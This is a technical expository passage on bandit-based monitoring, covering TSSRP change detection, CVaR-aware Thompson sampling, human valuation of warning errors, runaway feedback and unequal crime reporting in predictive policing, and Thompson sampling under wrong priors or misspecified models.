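That calculation assumes that someone reads the affected stream at every step. This is often impossible because sensors run on batteries, share limited bandwidth or outnumber the staff who would check them. *Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control* (Zhang and Mei, 2020) combines the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic with Thompson sampling for this case, in a method called TSSRP. The method monitors K independent data streams, each treated as an arm, but reads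 only q of them at each step. A few streams change at some unknown time, and the method must raise one alarm for the whole system.

For each stream k, TSSRP keeps two numbers: Rₖ, which measures the evidence for a change and starts at 0, and Lₖ, the running product of the stream's likelihood ratios, which starts at 1. Each step works as follows:

1. For every stream it reads, the learner sets Rₖ ← (Rₖ + 1) × f₁(x)/f₀(x) and Lₖ ← Lₖ × f₁(x)/f₀(x).
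2. For every other stream, it sets Rₖ ← Rₖ + 1 and leaves Lₖ alone, as if the missing result had a likelihood ratio of 1.
3. It raises the alarm if the r largest values of Rₖ add up to at least a threshold A.
4. Otherwise it draws a random starting value R̃ₖ for each stream from a prior G, computes R*ₖ = Rₖ + LₖR̃ₖ, and reads the q streams with the highest R*ₖ at the next step.

Zhang and Mei prove that, in the limit where changes are very rare, R*ₖ behaves like a random draw of the odds that stream k has changed. Choosing the streams with the highest values is therefore a form of Thompson sampling, applied to the probability of a change instead of the hit rate.

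The yes/no example shows how the method explores. A site with R = 50 moves to 51 if nobody inspects it, to about 46 after a miss and to 510 after a hit. A site that yields only misses settles at R = 10, because (10 + 1) × 0.909 = 10. Uninspected sites gain 1 at every step, so they soon overtake it and are inspected instead.

The same rule controls false alarms. While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1, so every Rₖ grows by 1 per step on average, whether or not the learner reads that stream. The sum over all K streams grows by K per step, and it must have reached at least A when the alarm goes off. Hence

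ARL ≥ A / K

With 100 streams, a threshold of 100,000 guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000. In practice, Zhang and Mei use simulation to find the lowest threshold that gives the desired ARL, because a lower threshold shortens the detection delay. They prove that the learner keeps returning to every stream while nothing has changed, but they could not prove any bound on that delay, so the evidence on speed comes from simulations.

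### How quickly TSSRP raises the alarm

In the main simulation, the learner read 10 of 100 streams at each step, and the mean of one or more streams rose from 0 to 1.5 at the first step. Zhang and Mei set the ARL to 1,000 for every method and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. They mainly compared their method with TRAS, which Mei had earlier proposed with two colleagues. TRAS keeps a CuSum for each stream and, at every step, adds a fixed bonus to those it does not read. The user has to tune this bonus. They also tested RSADA, which uses only the ranks of the measurements. The table gives the average delay in steps.

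| Method | 1 stream changed | 5 changed | 10 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSSRP, prior favouring ten streams that include the changed ones | 12.2 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| TSSRP, same uniform prior for all streams | 18.8 | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| TSSRP without random draws | 19.4 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| TRAS, best of three bonuses | 36.1 | 17.0 | 11.9 |
| TRAS, worst of three bonuses | 63.4 | 30.5 | 22.9 |
| RSADA | 71.9 | 26.9 | 18.5 |

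If the changing stream were known in advance, a detector could raise the alarm after about 6 steps. TSSRP has to search for it, which takes about 13 more steps. That is a good result, since reading all 100 streams once takes 10 steps.

Thompson sampling's random draws had almost no effect on the delays here. Without them, the method reads the streams with the highest Rₖ. Most of the exploration comes from adding 1 to the Rₖ of every unread stream. The draws helped more when the true shift was 2 but the method assumed 1.5. With one changed stream, the delay was then 8.6 steps with the uniform prior, 12.8 without draws, and 27.0 for the best version of TRAS.

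Some features of the test favoured TSSRP. All methods except RSADA knew the correct noise distribution. The alarm also used the ten largest statistics, which put TRAS at a disadvantage. When Zhang and Mei used the three largest instead, the best TRAS delay for one changed stream fell from 36.1 to 32.3 steps and the worst from 63.4 to 40.9, while the TSSRP delay stayed at about 19. The benefit of a good prior is probably also larger in this test than in practice. At the first step every Rₖ is still zero, so the prior determines which streams the learner reads next.

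TSSRP still beat TRAS when the noise had heavier tails than TSSRP assumes. But Zhang and Mei had reset the alarm threshold by simulating the same noise, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms an agency would get if it misjudged the noise.

Detection can also be very slow when the change is smaller than assumed. In the yes/no example, which assumes a jump from 1% to 10%, the average log-likelihood ratio is positive only if the new rate is above about 4%. If the rate tripled to 3%, the readings would, on average, still count against a change. Zhang and Mei therefore advise setting f₁ to the smallest change that matters.

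The first of two applications was a model of hot forming, a metalworking process with five linked variables, of which the learner read two at a time. With one changed root variable and an ARL of 100, TSSRP took 5.8 steps to detect the change and the best TRAS setting took 8.2. Before a change, the learner read each variable about 40% of the time. When two variables had changed, it read them 72% and 61% of the time and each of the others about 22%. The data came from a published model, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method works on real measurements.

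The second application used a real video of the sun with 300 frames of 67,744 pixels, in which two solar flares appear at about frames 187 and 216. After removing the background, Zhang and Mei let TSSRP read 2,000 pixels per frame, about 3% of the image. It detected the flares at frames 192 and 217. A method that used every pixel detected them at 191 and 217, and TRAS at 190 and 221. TSSRP was therefore at most one frame slower than the method that used every pixel, although two flares in one recording are a small sample.

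### Later detectors with guarantees on delay

Other researchers have since proved bounds on the detection delay for different sampling rules. In *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021) derived a lower bound on the delay for learners that see only the sensors they choose, and gave an algorithm whose delay matches that bound when false alarms are rare.

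Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Look*, use UCB instead of Thompson sampling and read one stream at a time. Their learner treats the log-likelihood ratio of each reading as its reward and reads the stream with the highest value of

m̂ₖ + √(4v log W / Nₖ)

where m̂ₖ is the stream's average reward, Nₖ is the number of times the learner has read it, and v reflects how noisy the rewards are. A single CuSum combines the readings from all streams. Every W steps, the learner discards its averages and counts and starts again, but it keeps the CuSum. Without these restarts, it would settle on whichever stream had the highest average before the change and rarely look at the others. The restarts thus do the same job as a sliding window, but only for the choice of stream, so the evidence for a change survives.

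Huang and colleagues prove that the delay approaches log(ARL)/I for the most strongly affected stream, the same delay as if the learner had known which stream that was. The proof applies as W and log(ARL) both grow and W becomes small relative to log(ARL). Even for an ARL of one million, log(ARL) is only 13.8, and a W much smaller than that would not let the learner try each of 100 streams once between restarts. Users would therefore have to check the delay by simulation for realistic false-alarm rates. On synthetic data, Huang and colleagues report shorter delays than earlier methods.

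Other work drops some of the simplifying assumptions. In *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale (2026) use a learner that estimates the size of the change from the data, so the user doesn't need to know it beforehand. The learner switches streams at random less and less often. For yes/no results, *Change detection with adaptive sampling for binary responses* (2025) keeps a minimum probability of sampling every production line, which also keeps every propensity above zero, as inverse propensity weighting requires.

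TSSRP also treats the streams as independent. *Adaptive Partially-Observed Sequential Change Detection and Isolation* (2022) criticises the method for looking for failures one sensor at a time, when a single fault may affect many sensors in a recognisable pattern. *Partially-Observable Sequential Change-Point Detection for Autocorrelated Data via Upper Confidence Region* (2024) handles measurements that depend on earlier ones. This dependence can look like a change when ordinary likelihood ratios are used.

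### Average reward and rare large losses

A change detector is designed to detect changes with a short delay at a given rate of false alarms. Ordinary Thompson sampling maximises average reward, which can lead it to neglect rare disasters even when its data are perfect. Suppose an inspection prevents any loss the plant would have caused that day. Plant A would cause a loss of 10 on one day in five, and plant B a loss of 100 on one day in a hundred. An inspection prevents an average loss of 2 at A and 1 at B, so the learner ends up inspecting A almost every day.

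Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the average loss in the worst cases. For a loss X and a level α between 0 and 1, let v be the smallest number such that X is at most v with probability α or more. Then

CVaR = v + E[max(X − v, 0)] / (1 − α)

With α = 0.95, the CVaR is the average loss over the worst 5% of days. Plant A loses 10 on each of those days, so its CVaR is 10. Plant B loses 100 on one in five of them and nothing on the rest, so its CVaR is 20 and it now ranks first. The ranking depends on α. At 0.9 the plants tie, and below that A ranks first again. Choosing α therefore means deciding how rare a disaster can be and still attract inspections.

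Chang, Zhu and Tan (2020), in *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits*, build CVaR into Thompson sampling for a learner that bears the losses of the arm it chooses. A buyer choosing between suppliers is in this position. In each round, the learner draws a plausible mean and spread for every arm and computes the CVaR they imply. It discards arms whose CVaR exceeds a fixed limit, then picks the arm with the lowest drawn mean from the rest. If no arm meets the limit, it picks the one with the lowest CVaR. At the end, it reports whether any arm seemed to meet the limit. An inspection agency would reverse the ranking and visit the site with the highest CVaR.

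Chang and colleagues report that their method has lower regret than rival methods based on confidence bounds. However, their formula for the CVaR of normally distributed losses does not follow from the definition above, which gives the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations at α = 0.95. Their formula weights the mean differently, so their results do not carry over directly to CVaR as defined here.

The normal distribution is also a poor model for rare disasters. At α = 0.99, plant B's true CVaR is 100, but a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives about 27. More inspections would not correct this, because the error comes from the assumed shape. A learner that assumes no shape needs data that include some disasters, and there is a 37% chance that 100 visits to B would find none.

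*Risk-Aware Decision Making in Restless Bandits* (Akbarzadeh, Adulyasak and Delage, 2024) addresses the same problem by applying a utility function to each arm's total reward. If the function is concave, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. In a restless bandit, arms keep changing while the learner attends to others, as machines do when they wear out between services. The paper's version of Thompson sampling learns how the arms change, and its regret per episode provably falls towards zero. In the paper's experiments on machine replacement and patient scheduling, the approach reduced exposure to bad outcomes.

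### How people weigh false alarms against missed events

Someone still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. An agency could ask the people who will receive the warnings, but an experiment in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) suggests that people judge this trade-off poorly.

The experimenters recruited 207 people, mostly students, at the University of Arkansas in 2021 and 2025. Each started with $25 and faced a random draw from a set of black and white balls. A black ball cost $20 unless the subject had paid $5 for protection, so the cost-loss threshold for protection without a signal was 25%. Subjects could also receive a warning signal from a randomly chosen "gremlin". Honest gremlins reported the ball's true color, while others always said black or always said white. Subjects knew the mix of gremlins, which set the rates of false alarms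 and missed events.

Subjects went through four tasks of six rounds each:

- decide about protection without a signal;
- decide about protection for each possible signal;
- estimate the probability of a black ball after each signal;
- state how much they would pay for a signal, from $0 to $5.

At the end, one randomly chosen round determined their payment. In the last three tasks, the chance of a black ball was 10%, 20%, 30% or 50%.

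The value of a signal to someone who maximises average earnings depends strongly on how common the event is:

| Signal | Value if 10% of balls are black | Value if 50% are black |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| 20% false alarm rate, no missed events | $0.60 | $2.00 |
| 20% of events missed, no false alarms | $1.20 | $1.00 |

When an event is more common, missed events do more damage and false alarms do less, because there are fewer occasions for a false alarm.

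On average, subjects offered about what the signals were worth, but only 22% of offers were within 50 cents of the true value. They overpaid for poor signals and underpaid for good ones. When black balls were rare (10% or 20%), they overpaid by an average of 61 cents for signals whose only errors were false alarms. Among risk-neutral subjects with accurate beliefs, the gap between offer and value widened by 58 cents for each extra dollar of expected false-alarm costs. When black balls were common, it widened by 37 cents for each extra dollar of expected costs from missed events.

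Ugarov and colleagues examined several explanations, including attitudes to risk, exaggerated fear of unlikely events and the order of the rounds, but none accounted for the whole pattern. The explanation that fit best was that many subjects treated the two kinds of error alike and looked only at how often a signal was wrong. Seventy of 206 subjects mentioned the number or presence of dishonest gremlins when asked about their strategy. The protection decisions are consistent with this explanation. If a source's only fault was false alarms, its all-clear was always right, yet 28% of subjects still paid for protection after one, compared with 5% when the source was fully honest.

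For rare events, people may therefore ask for an overly sensitive warning system. Stephenson's argument for accepting more false alarms to avoid ruinous losses still holds, but an agency should base that choice on the size of the losses, not on a survey of people's preferences. Ugarov and colleagues suggest explaining a warning's errors more clearly, and cite evidence that doctors interpret medical tests better when they see expected frequencies. For example, if 10% of the balls are black, a 20% false alarm rate means 18 false alarms and 10 real events in every 100 draws.

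The experiment used small stakes, and subjects used each signal only briefly. Ugarov and colleagues suspect that people who choose an oversensitive alarm may later ignore it. They mention the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a general safety alarm had been switched off before the fatal 2010 blowout so that false alarms would not wake people at night.

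## Predictive policing and data collected only where the system looks

Change detectors such as TSSRP keep returning to data streams they have not checked for a while, but a police force that sends patrols wherever earlier patrols found crime has no such safeguard. Its feedback is selective because patrols find crime only in the places they visit.

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime is likely, so that police can patrol there. PredPol, the best-known product, uses a model borrowed from the study of earthquakes. As Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, describe it, the predicted crime rate in area r at time t is

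λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σᵢ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μᵣ is the area's background rate and the sum covers earlier incidents there, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the predicted rate by θω, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. The model uses only recorded incidents. Officers on patrol discover some of these, and residents report the others.

### Drug arrests and drug use in Oakland

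Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared two maps of drug crime in Oakland, California. One showed drug arrests in 2010. The other showed the estimated number of drug users in each grid square, based on a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly and varied mainly with population density, but arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the rest of the city.

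They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups. This run did not yet include feedback, and the disparity came entirely from the records.

In a second run, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols find more crime where they spend more time. They added 20% to the crimes observed in each targeted square and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The gap between the predicted rates in targeted squares and elsewhere then kept growing. The simulation shows how a feedback loop can arise, but because the 20% was an assumption, it does not show how strong the loop is in a real city.

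### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues built on this work by reducing the loop to one patrol and two districts, A and B. An urn contains balls labelled A or B, and each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, note its label and put it back.
2. Send the patrol to that district.
3. If the patrol finds an incident, which happens with probability λ_A in A and λ_B in B, add a ball with the same label.

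Let N be the number of balls and x the share labelled A. The patrol finds an incident in A with probability xλ_A, which raises x by (1 − x)/(N + 1). It finds one in B with probability (1 − x)λ_B, which lowers x by x/(N + 1). The expected change in x per day is therefore

x(1 − x)(λ_A − λ_B) / (N + 1)

From any value between 0 and 1, x drifts upwards if A has the higher rate and downwards if B does, and the drift stops only when one district has all the patrols. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. They want each district to receive patrols in proportion to its crime, which would give B 52%, but in the long run B gets all of them.

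The urn goes wrong because it counts findings but not visits. If B already gets 60% of the patrols, it will produce about 62% of the findings. The urn counts all of that lead as evidence of crime, although most of it comes from the extra visits.

The shift to B can be very slow, however. Starting from 100 balls for each district, the number of B balls would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before B's share reached 90%. Discarding old data helps a learner follow changes in risk, and here it also greatly speeds up the shift by removing the findings that kept patrols going to A. If each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and there are enough patrols for chance to even out, B's share reaches 90% in about six and a half years.

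When the two rates are equal, the drift is zero and the share changes only by chance. Early findings change it most because the urn holds few balls at first. A's long-run share follows a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, where n_A and n_B are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball each, every final split is equally likely. With ten each, A's final share lies between 29% and 71% in 95% of cases. The police would see a lasting difference between two identical districts, and further patrols would not correct it.

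### Discarding findings from heavily patrolled districts

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn by keeping each finding with a probability equal to the other district's share of the balls. If x is A's share, the learner keeps a finding in A with probability 1 − x and a finding in B with probability x. To do this, it draws a second ball after each finding and adds a ball for the finding only if the second ball has the other district's label.

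The expected number of new balls per day is then x(1 − x)λ_A for A and x(1 − x)λ_B for B. The factor x(1 − x) cancels, so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true rates, however unequal the patrols are. The expected daily change in x becomes

x(1 − x)[(1 − x)λ_A − xλ_B] / (N + 1)

which is zero at x = λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B). Below that value x tends to rise, and above it x tends to fall. With rates of 10% and 11%, A's share settles at 47.6%.

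The correction discards much of the data. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the learner discards nine in ten findings from A and one in ten from B, so only 18% of all findings remain when crime rates are equal. Inverse propensity weighting, which Ensign and colleagues describe as a close relative of their method, would keep every finding but reweight it. The filter's practical advantage is that a police force can apply it to the data it feeds into PredPol without changing the software.

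### Simulations with Oakland data

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn model on Lum and Isaac's data. They used the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, Top1 and Top2, and a third district chosen at random. They set the starting balls from the historical records and the true rates from the drug-use estimates.

| District | Starting balls | Estimated drug incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
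| Top1 | 609 | 3.69 |
| Top2 | 379 | 2.82 |
| Random | 7 | 2.36 |

Top1 had about 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random district, but only slightly more than 1.5 times as much estimated drug crime. If patrols were allocated in proportion to estimated drug crime, Top1 would get 56.7% of them when paired with Top2 and 61.0% when paired with the random district. Over 1,000 simulated days, with 1% of balls disappearing each day, the uncorrected urn moved towards sending every patrol to Top1. The corrected urn settled around the proportional shares in both pairings.

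Residents' reports weaken the loop because they reach the police whichever district the patrol visits. Suppose reports have weight w, discoveries have weight 1 − w, and both reflect the true rates. On an average day, the urn gains λ_A[w + (1 − w)x] balls for A and λ_B[w + (1 − w)(1 − x)] for B. It settles where A's share of the new balls equals x. Solving for x with the Oakland rates gives Top1's long-run share of patrols without the correction:

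| Weight of residents' reports | Paired with Top2 | Paired with the random district |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 66% |
| 100% | 57% | 61% |

Ensign and colleagues simulated equal weights and found that the urn still settled on the wrong shares. The error was only three to five percentage points, however, compared with a complete takeover without reports. The loop therefore becomes extreme only when almost all the data come from patrols.

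When the data include both discoveries and reports, Ensign and colleagues filter only the discoveries and give extra weight to reports from the district that had no patrol that day. In their simulation, the shares then appeared to converge to the true values. The extra weight is unnecessary, though, because by the same calculation it puts Top1's share against Top2 at about 55%, while weighting all reports equally gives exactly the true share of 56.7%.

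They also tested PredPol's own model, retraining it daily on the previous 180 days of incidents. In 300 one-year runs without filtering, its patrol shares fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the true values. With filtering, the shares still fluctuated, but around the true values. Unlike the urn, PredPol still seemed open to runaway feedback when they added many residents' reports, unless they also filtered the discoveries.

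### Replacing the urn with Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling avoids the urn's main flaw because it counts misses as well as hits. Suppose patrols have made 90 findings in 900 visits to A and 10 findings in 100 visits to B. The urn would have gained nine times as many balls for A as for B. Thompson sampling, starting from a Beta(1,1) prior, has posterior means of 10.1% for A and 10.8% for B, and would send the next patrol to B slightly more than half the time. Early chance results therefore don't permanently determine where patrols go.

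With true rates of 10% and 11%, Thompson sampling would also end up sending nearly all patrols to B. This is the right result for a learner that maximises findings, but a failure if patrols should be proportional to crime. Early warning, however, depends on the estimates. Thompson sampling's posterior for A would stay centred near 10%, though somewhat wide, while the urn's share for A would shrink towards zero and give no information about the risk there.

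Exploration cannot correct for unequal reporting, however. Suppose site A has a true incident rate of 10% but only 40% of its incidents enter the records, while site B has a true rate of 5% and all of its incidents are recorded. The recorded rates are then 4% and 5%, so the learner settles on B, and more data only strengthen the wrong ranking. Regret per round calculated from the records falls towards zero, but the true expected regret is 0.05 incidents for each visit to B. A would rank first only if more than half of its incidents entered the records.

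The urn correction fails in the same way. It would settle at a ratio of 4 to 5 and give A 44% of the patrols instead of the 67% justified by its true rate. Inverse propensity weighting would also return an estimate of 4%, because it adjusts for how often the learner visits a site, not for what is missing from the records.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, studied this problem without patrol data. They used a survey of about 10,000 people across all 19 districts of Bogotá, Colombia, on whether they had been victims of crime and had told the police. They simulated crimes, removed the share that victims in each district would not report, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. They generated the simulated crimes with a similar model, which minimized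 errors from using the wrong model.

The predicted hot spots moved from high-crime districts with little reporting to districts with high or medium crime and more reporting. Patrols based on these forecasts would neglect some dangerous districts and over-police others, even though no feedback loop was involved.

If the reporting rate at site A is known to be 40%, dividing the recorded 4% by 0.4 gives the true 10%. But the reporting rate has to come from outside the learner's data, and it is uncertain. If 40 of 100 surveyed victims had reported the crime, the 95% interval for the reporting rate would run from about 30% to 50%, and the corrected estimate could be from 8% to 13%. Few cities have even that much information. Akpinar and colleagues point out that the main US survey publishes rates only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas.

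Later work has tried to build such corrections into the models. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) fits a PredPol-type model to incomplete records and uses the Bogotá reporting rates to simulate the missing crimes. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks instead for areas whose reporting patterns differ from those of similar areas. An agency can use these differences to decide where to investigate its records, but the paper stresses that they are not estimates of missing crime.

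### How defenders of the systems reply

PredPol first replied to Lum and Isaac that it uses neither drug offences nor arrests to make predictions. It also told The Markup (2021) that its algorithm uses no data on race. The point about arrests is strong for burglary and theft. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses supply about 80% of crime reports and police on the scene about 6%. In the urn model, such a mix leaves very little feedback.

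Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data included crime reports that had not led to an arrest, and that neighbourhoods also differ in how much crime residents report. Akpinar and colleagues' results support her second point. Using residents' reports weakens the feedback loop but does not correct for unequal reporting, and omitting race from the model does not help if reporting varies by neighbourhood.

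Defenders also argue that patrols deter crime instead of merely finding more of it. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested the type of model behind PredPol in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Each day officers received a map of 20 squares, 500 feet on a side, made by either the algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random. With an average amount of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4% under the algorithm's maps and 3.5% under the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

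Deterrence would counteract a runaway feedback loop, because reports would fall in the places that patrols visit. It would also make the data harder to use for warnings, because a low count could mean that a place is safe even without patrols, or only while they continue.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used the same trial to test for racial bias. The shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days (p = 0.70). Arrests and recorded crime inside the marked squares were both roughly twice as high when the algorithm chose the squares as when analysts did. Arrests per recorded crime were similar under both methods in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

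These results are reassuring about the immediate effect of replacing an analyst's map with the algorithm's, but they provide little evidence about feedback. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the records would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial also could not show whether arrests were biased to begin with. They add that their optimism does not extend to systems that use arrests or offences that officers have discretion to pursue. Two of the three researchers worked on the original trial, and Akpinar and colleagues describe the study as the work of researchers affiliated with PredPol.

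Predictive policing should also be compared with what police would do without the software. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol's model with hot-spot policing, which sends officers to areas with many recent crimes. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight settings. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of them. It also had the smallest gap between the average share of police in black neighbourhoods and in white neighbourhoods in five settings.

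In the simulation, patrols under PredPol became more unequal between neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings. Under hot-spot policing, this happened in six settings with one month of data and in three with a year of data. PredPol tended to move officers towards black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assaults and towards white ones when it used records of all crimes. The simulation used the same 40% reporting rate for every neighbourhood, so it does not measure the added effect of unequal reporting.

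### What became of the products and rules

PredPol later renamed itself Geolitica. Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas* (2023), citing WIRED, reported that SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, was taking over Geolitica's staff, patents and customers. According to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from the US think tank R Street Institute, stand-alone predictive policing had largely receded by July 2026, and companies were building forecasts into broader products. The institute still considers the approach promising but advises police to adopt it only with independent validation and regular bias checks.

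In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. Since February 2025, the European Union has prohibited systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. That prohibition concerns forecasts about people, whereas the feedback and reporting problems in Oakland and Bogotá arise from forecasts about places. In July 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* found no consistent national framework for police use of AI in the United States.

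Government use has also spread to financial data. According to Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, 404 Media reported in September 2026 that US Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity to select drivers for local police to stop. The drivers were not suspected of any specific crime. If the results of these stops were used to update the selection model, it would again be learning from selective feedback.

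## Thompson sampling with a wrong prior or a wrong model

In Bogotá the fault lay in the records, but a learner can also go wrong when every report is accurate and complete. Suppose an agency believes a site is safe and gives it a Beta(1,199) prior, which has a mean of 0.5%, but the true hit rate is 5%. After n inspections, the expected posterior mean is

(1 + 0.05n) / (200 + n)

which reaches 3% only after 250 inspections.

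Thompson sampling rarely visits a site that its prior wrongly treats as safe. Suppose the site's true hit rate is 5%, the learner starts with a Beta(1,199) prior for it, and the only alternative is a site with a known hit rate of 3%. The learner visits the supposedly safe site only when its draw for that site is above 3%. At first this happens with probability 0.97¹⁹⁹, or 0.23%, which is about once in 430 rounds, and each visit without a hit makes the next visit less likely. On average the learner takes about 20,800 rounds to find its first hit there, or 57 years at one inspection a day. With a flat Beta(1,1) prior, it would take an average of 50 rounds.

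Until that first hit, the estimate stays at or below 0.5%, so an agency that warns at 3% would not warn about a site where the risk is 5%. The search results would not reveal the problem, because the learner would keep finding hits at the other site at the expected rate.

The weight of the prior matters as much as its mean. Beta(0.1, 19.9) also has a mean of 0.5% but has a tenth of the weight. Its draws exceed 3% about 5% of the time, so the learner at first visits the site about once in 20 rounds. The expected posterior mean passes 3% after 25 inspections. An agency that is unsure of its prior can keep the mean and reduce the weight.

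### Combining several priors

Without exploration, a wrong prior can last for ever. *Reinforcing RCTs with Multiple Priors while Learning about External Validity* (Finan and Pouzo, 2023) describes a policymaker who knows that treatment A has an average effect of zero and wrongly believes that treatment B is harmful. The policymaker maximises expected benefit by never assigning B, and so never sees the results that would correct the belief. Some experimentation would prevent this, but Thompson sampling may experiment too little, as the site example shows.

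Finan and Pouzo propose starting with several priors, which may come from earlier experiments, expert opinion or the policymaker's own judgment. The learner updates each prior separately and averages the results, giving more weight to the priors that fit the new data better.

Suppose the agency gives equal weight to Beta(1,199) and a second prior, Beta(1,19), based on experience in another district. Thompson sampling would then visit the site in the first round with probability 0.28, instead of 0.0023 with the first prior alone. If 60 inspections produce 3 hits, the weight on the second prior rises to 92% and the combined estimate is 4.7%, whereas the first prior alone would give 1.5%.

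The method can only choose among the priors it receives, so if every source understates the risk, even the best prior may be badly wrong. Learning speed also depends heavily on exploration. Finan and Pouzo prove a bound on the estimate's error that is proportional to 1/(√t h²), where t is the number of stages in the experiment and h measures the amount of experimentation. Halving h makes this bound four times as large, and offsetting that takes sixteen times as many stages.

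A later revision of the paper adds a field test with Argentina's largest private bank. In February 2024 the bank sent emails about debt refinancing to about 15,500 clients who were behind on their payments. It expected emails showing the monthly payment to get more clicks than emails showing the high interest rate, but the opposite happened. In June the bank used these results as priors for an adaptive experiment in three regions, and the experiment in Buenos Aires stopped after only 294 emails. The test shows how much a good prior can shorten an experiment. It is weaker evidence that the method protects against bad priors, because the priors came from the same bank's clients four months earlier.

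### How regret depends on the prior

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, measure the cost of a poor prior in a simple case with two arms and two candidate models, one of which is true. Let p be the prior probability of the true model. Over T rounds, the regret of Thompson sampling is at most of order

√(T/p) when p is small, and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1.

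Liu and Li also construct problems in which the regret is this large, up to a constant factor. In the poor-prior problem, one arm is known to succeed half the time. The other arm succeeds slightly more often under the true model and slightly less often under the false one. Reducing p from 50% to 0.5% makes the worst-case regret about ten times as large.

The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true model's posterior probability stays constant on average from round to round. The chance that this probability ever falls from p to a lower value B is therefore at most B/p. If the learner initially gives the true model a probability of 50%, the chance that it ever falls to 1% is at most 2%. That upper bound rises to 50% when the starting probability is 2%, and a learner that gives the true model such a low probability seldom tries the arm that would raise it again.

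The bounds describe how regret grows but are too loose to predict its size. With p = 1% and 10,000 rounds, the lower bound on worst-case regret is about 4 lost successes, while the upper bound is larger than the number of rounds. Simulations support the growth pattern. In 2,000 runs of 10,000 rounds with a gap of 0.05 between the arms, average regret rose almost in proportion to 1/√p as p fell from 10% to 0.1%. The pattern was similar with five models.

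A low prior probability for the exact truth is not always harmful. A flat prior over thousands of combinations of hit rates gives each one a tiny probability, yet Thompson sampling performs well with it because similar combinations usually recommend the same arm. The worst case arises when the models lack this structure. EXP4, which weights expert recommendations and was designed for adversarial settings, has nearly the same worst-case bound, so the problem is not unique to Thompson sampling.

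### When none of the models is right

If the learner gives the truth a prior probability of zero, √(T/p) is infinite and the bound no longer limits the regret. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out what Thompson sampling then does in the long run. They also assume two arms and two models, but neither model has to be true. The process that produces the feedback and the learner's list of models both stay fixed.

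In each round, the learner picks a model at random according to the models' current probabilities, chooses the arm that model recommends, and updates the probabilities. Each result adds its log-likelihood ratio (model 1 over model 2) to S, the log odds of model 1 against model 2, much as in CuSum but without the resets. The long-run outcome depends on the average change in S at each arm, which is positive where model 1 fits the real results better and negative where model 2 does.

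If both models recommend the same arm, the learner always chooses it, and the posterior concentrates on whichever model better fits that arm's outcomes. The learner never tries the other arm, so it cannot correct the choice if the other arm is better.

More can happen when the models disagree. Suppose model 1 puts the hit rates at 10% for site A and 5% for site B, and model 2 has them the other way round. Model 1 therefore recommends A and model 2 recommends B. For yes/no findings, results from a site favour the 10% figure if the true rate is above about 7.2%, and the 5% figure if it is lower. Three patterns are possible:

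| Pattern | Example of true rates | Results from A favour | Results from B favour | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | A 9%, B 12% | Model 1 | Model 2 | The learner settles on one model and its site, depending on early luck |
| Uniform dominance | A 9%, B 6% | Model 1 | Model 1 | The learner settles on model 1 and site A |
| Self-defeating | A 4%, B 6% | Model 2 | Model 1 | The learner never settles and keeps switching sites |

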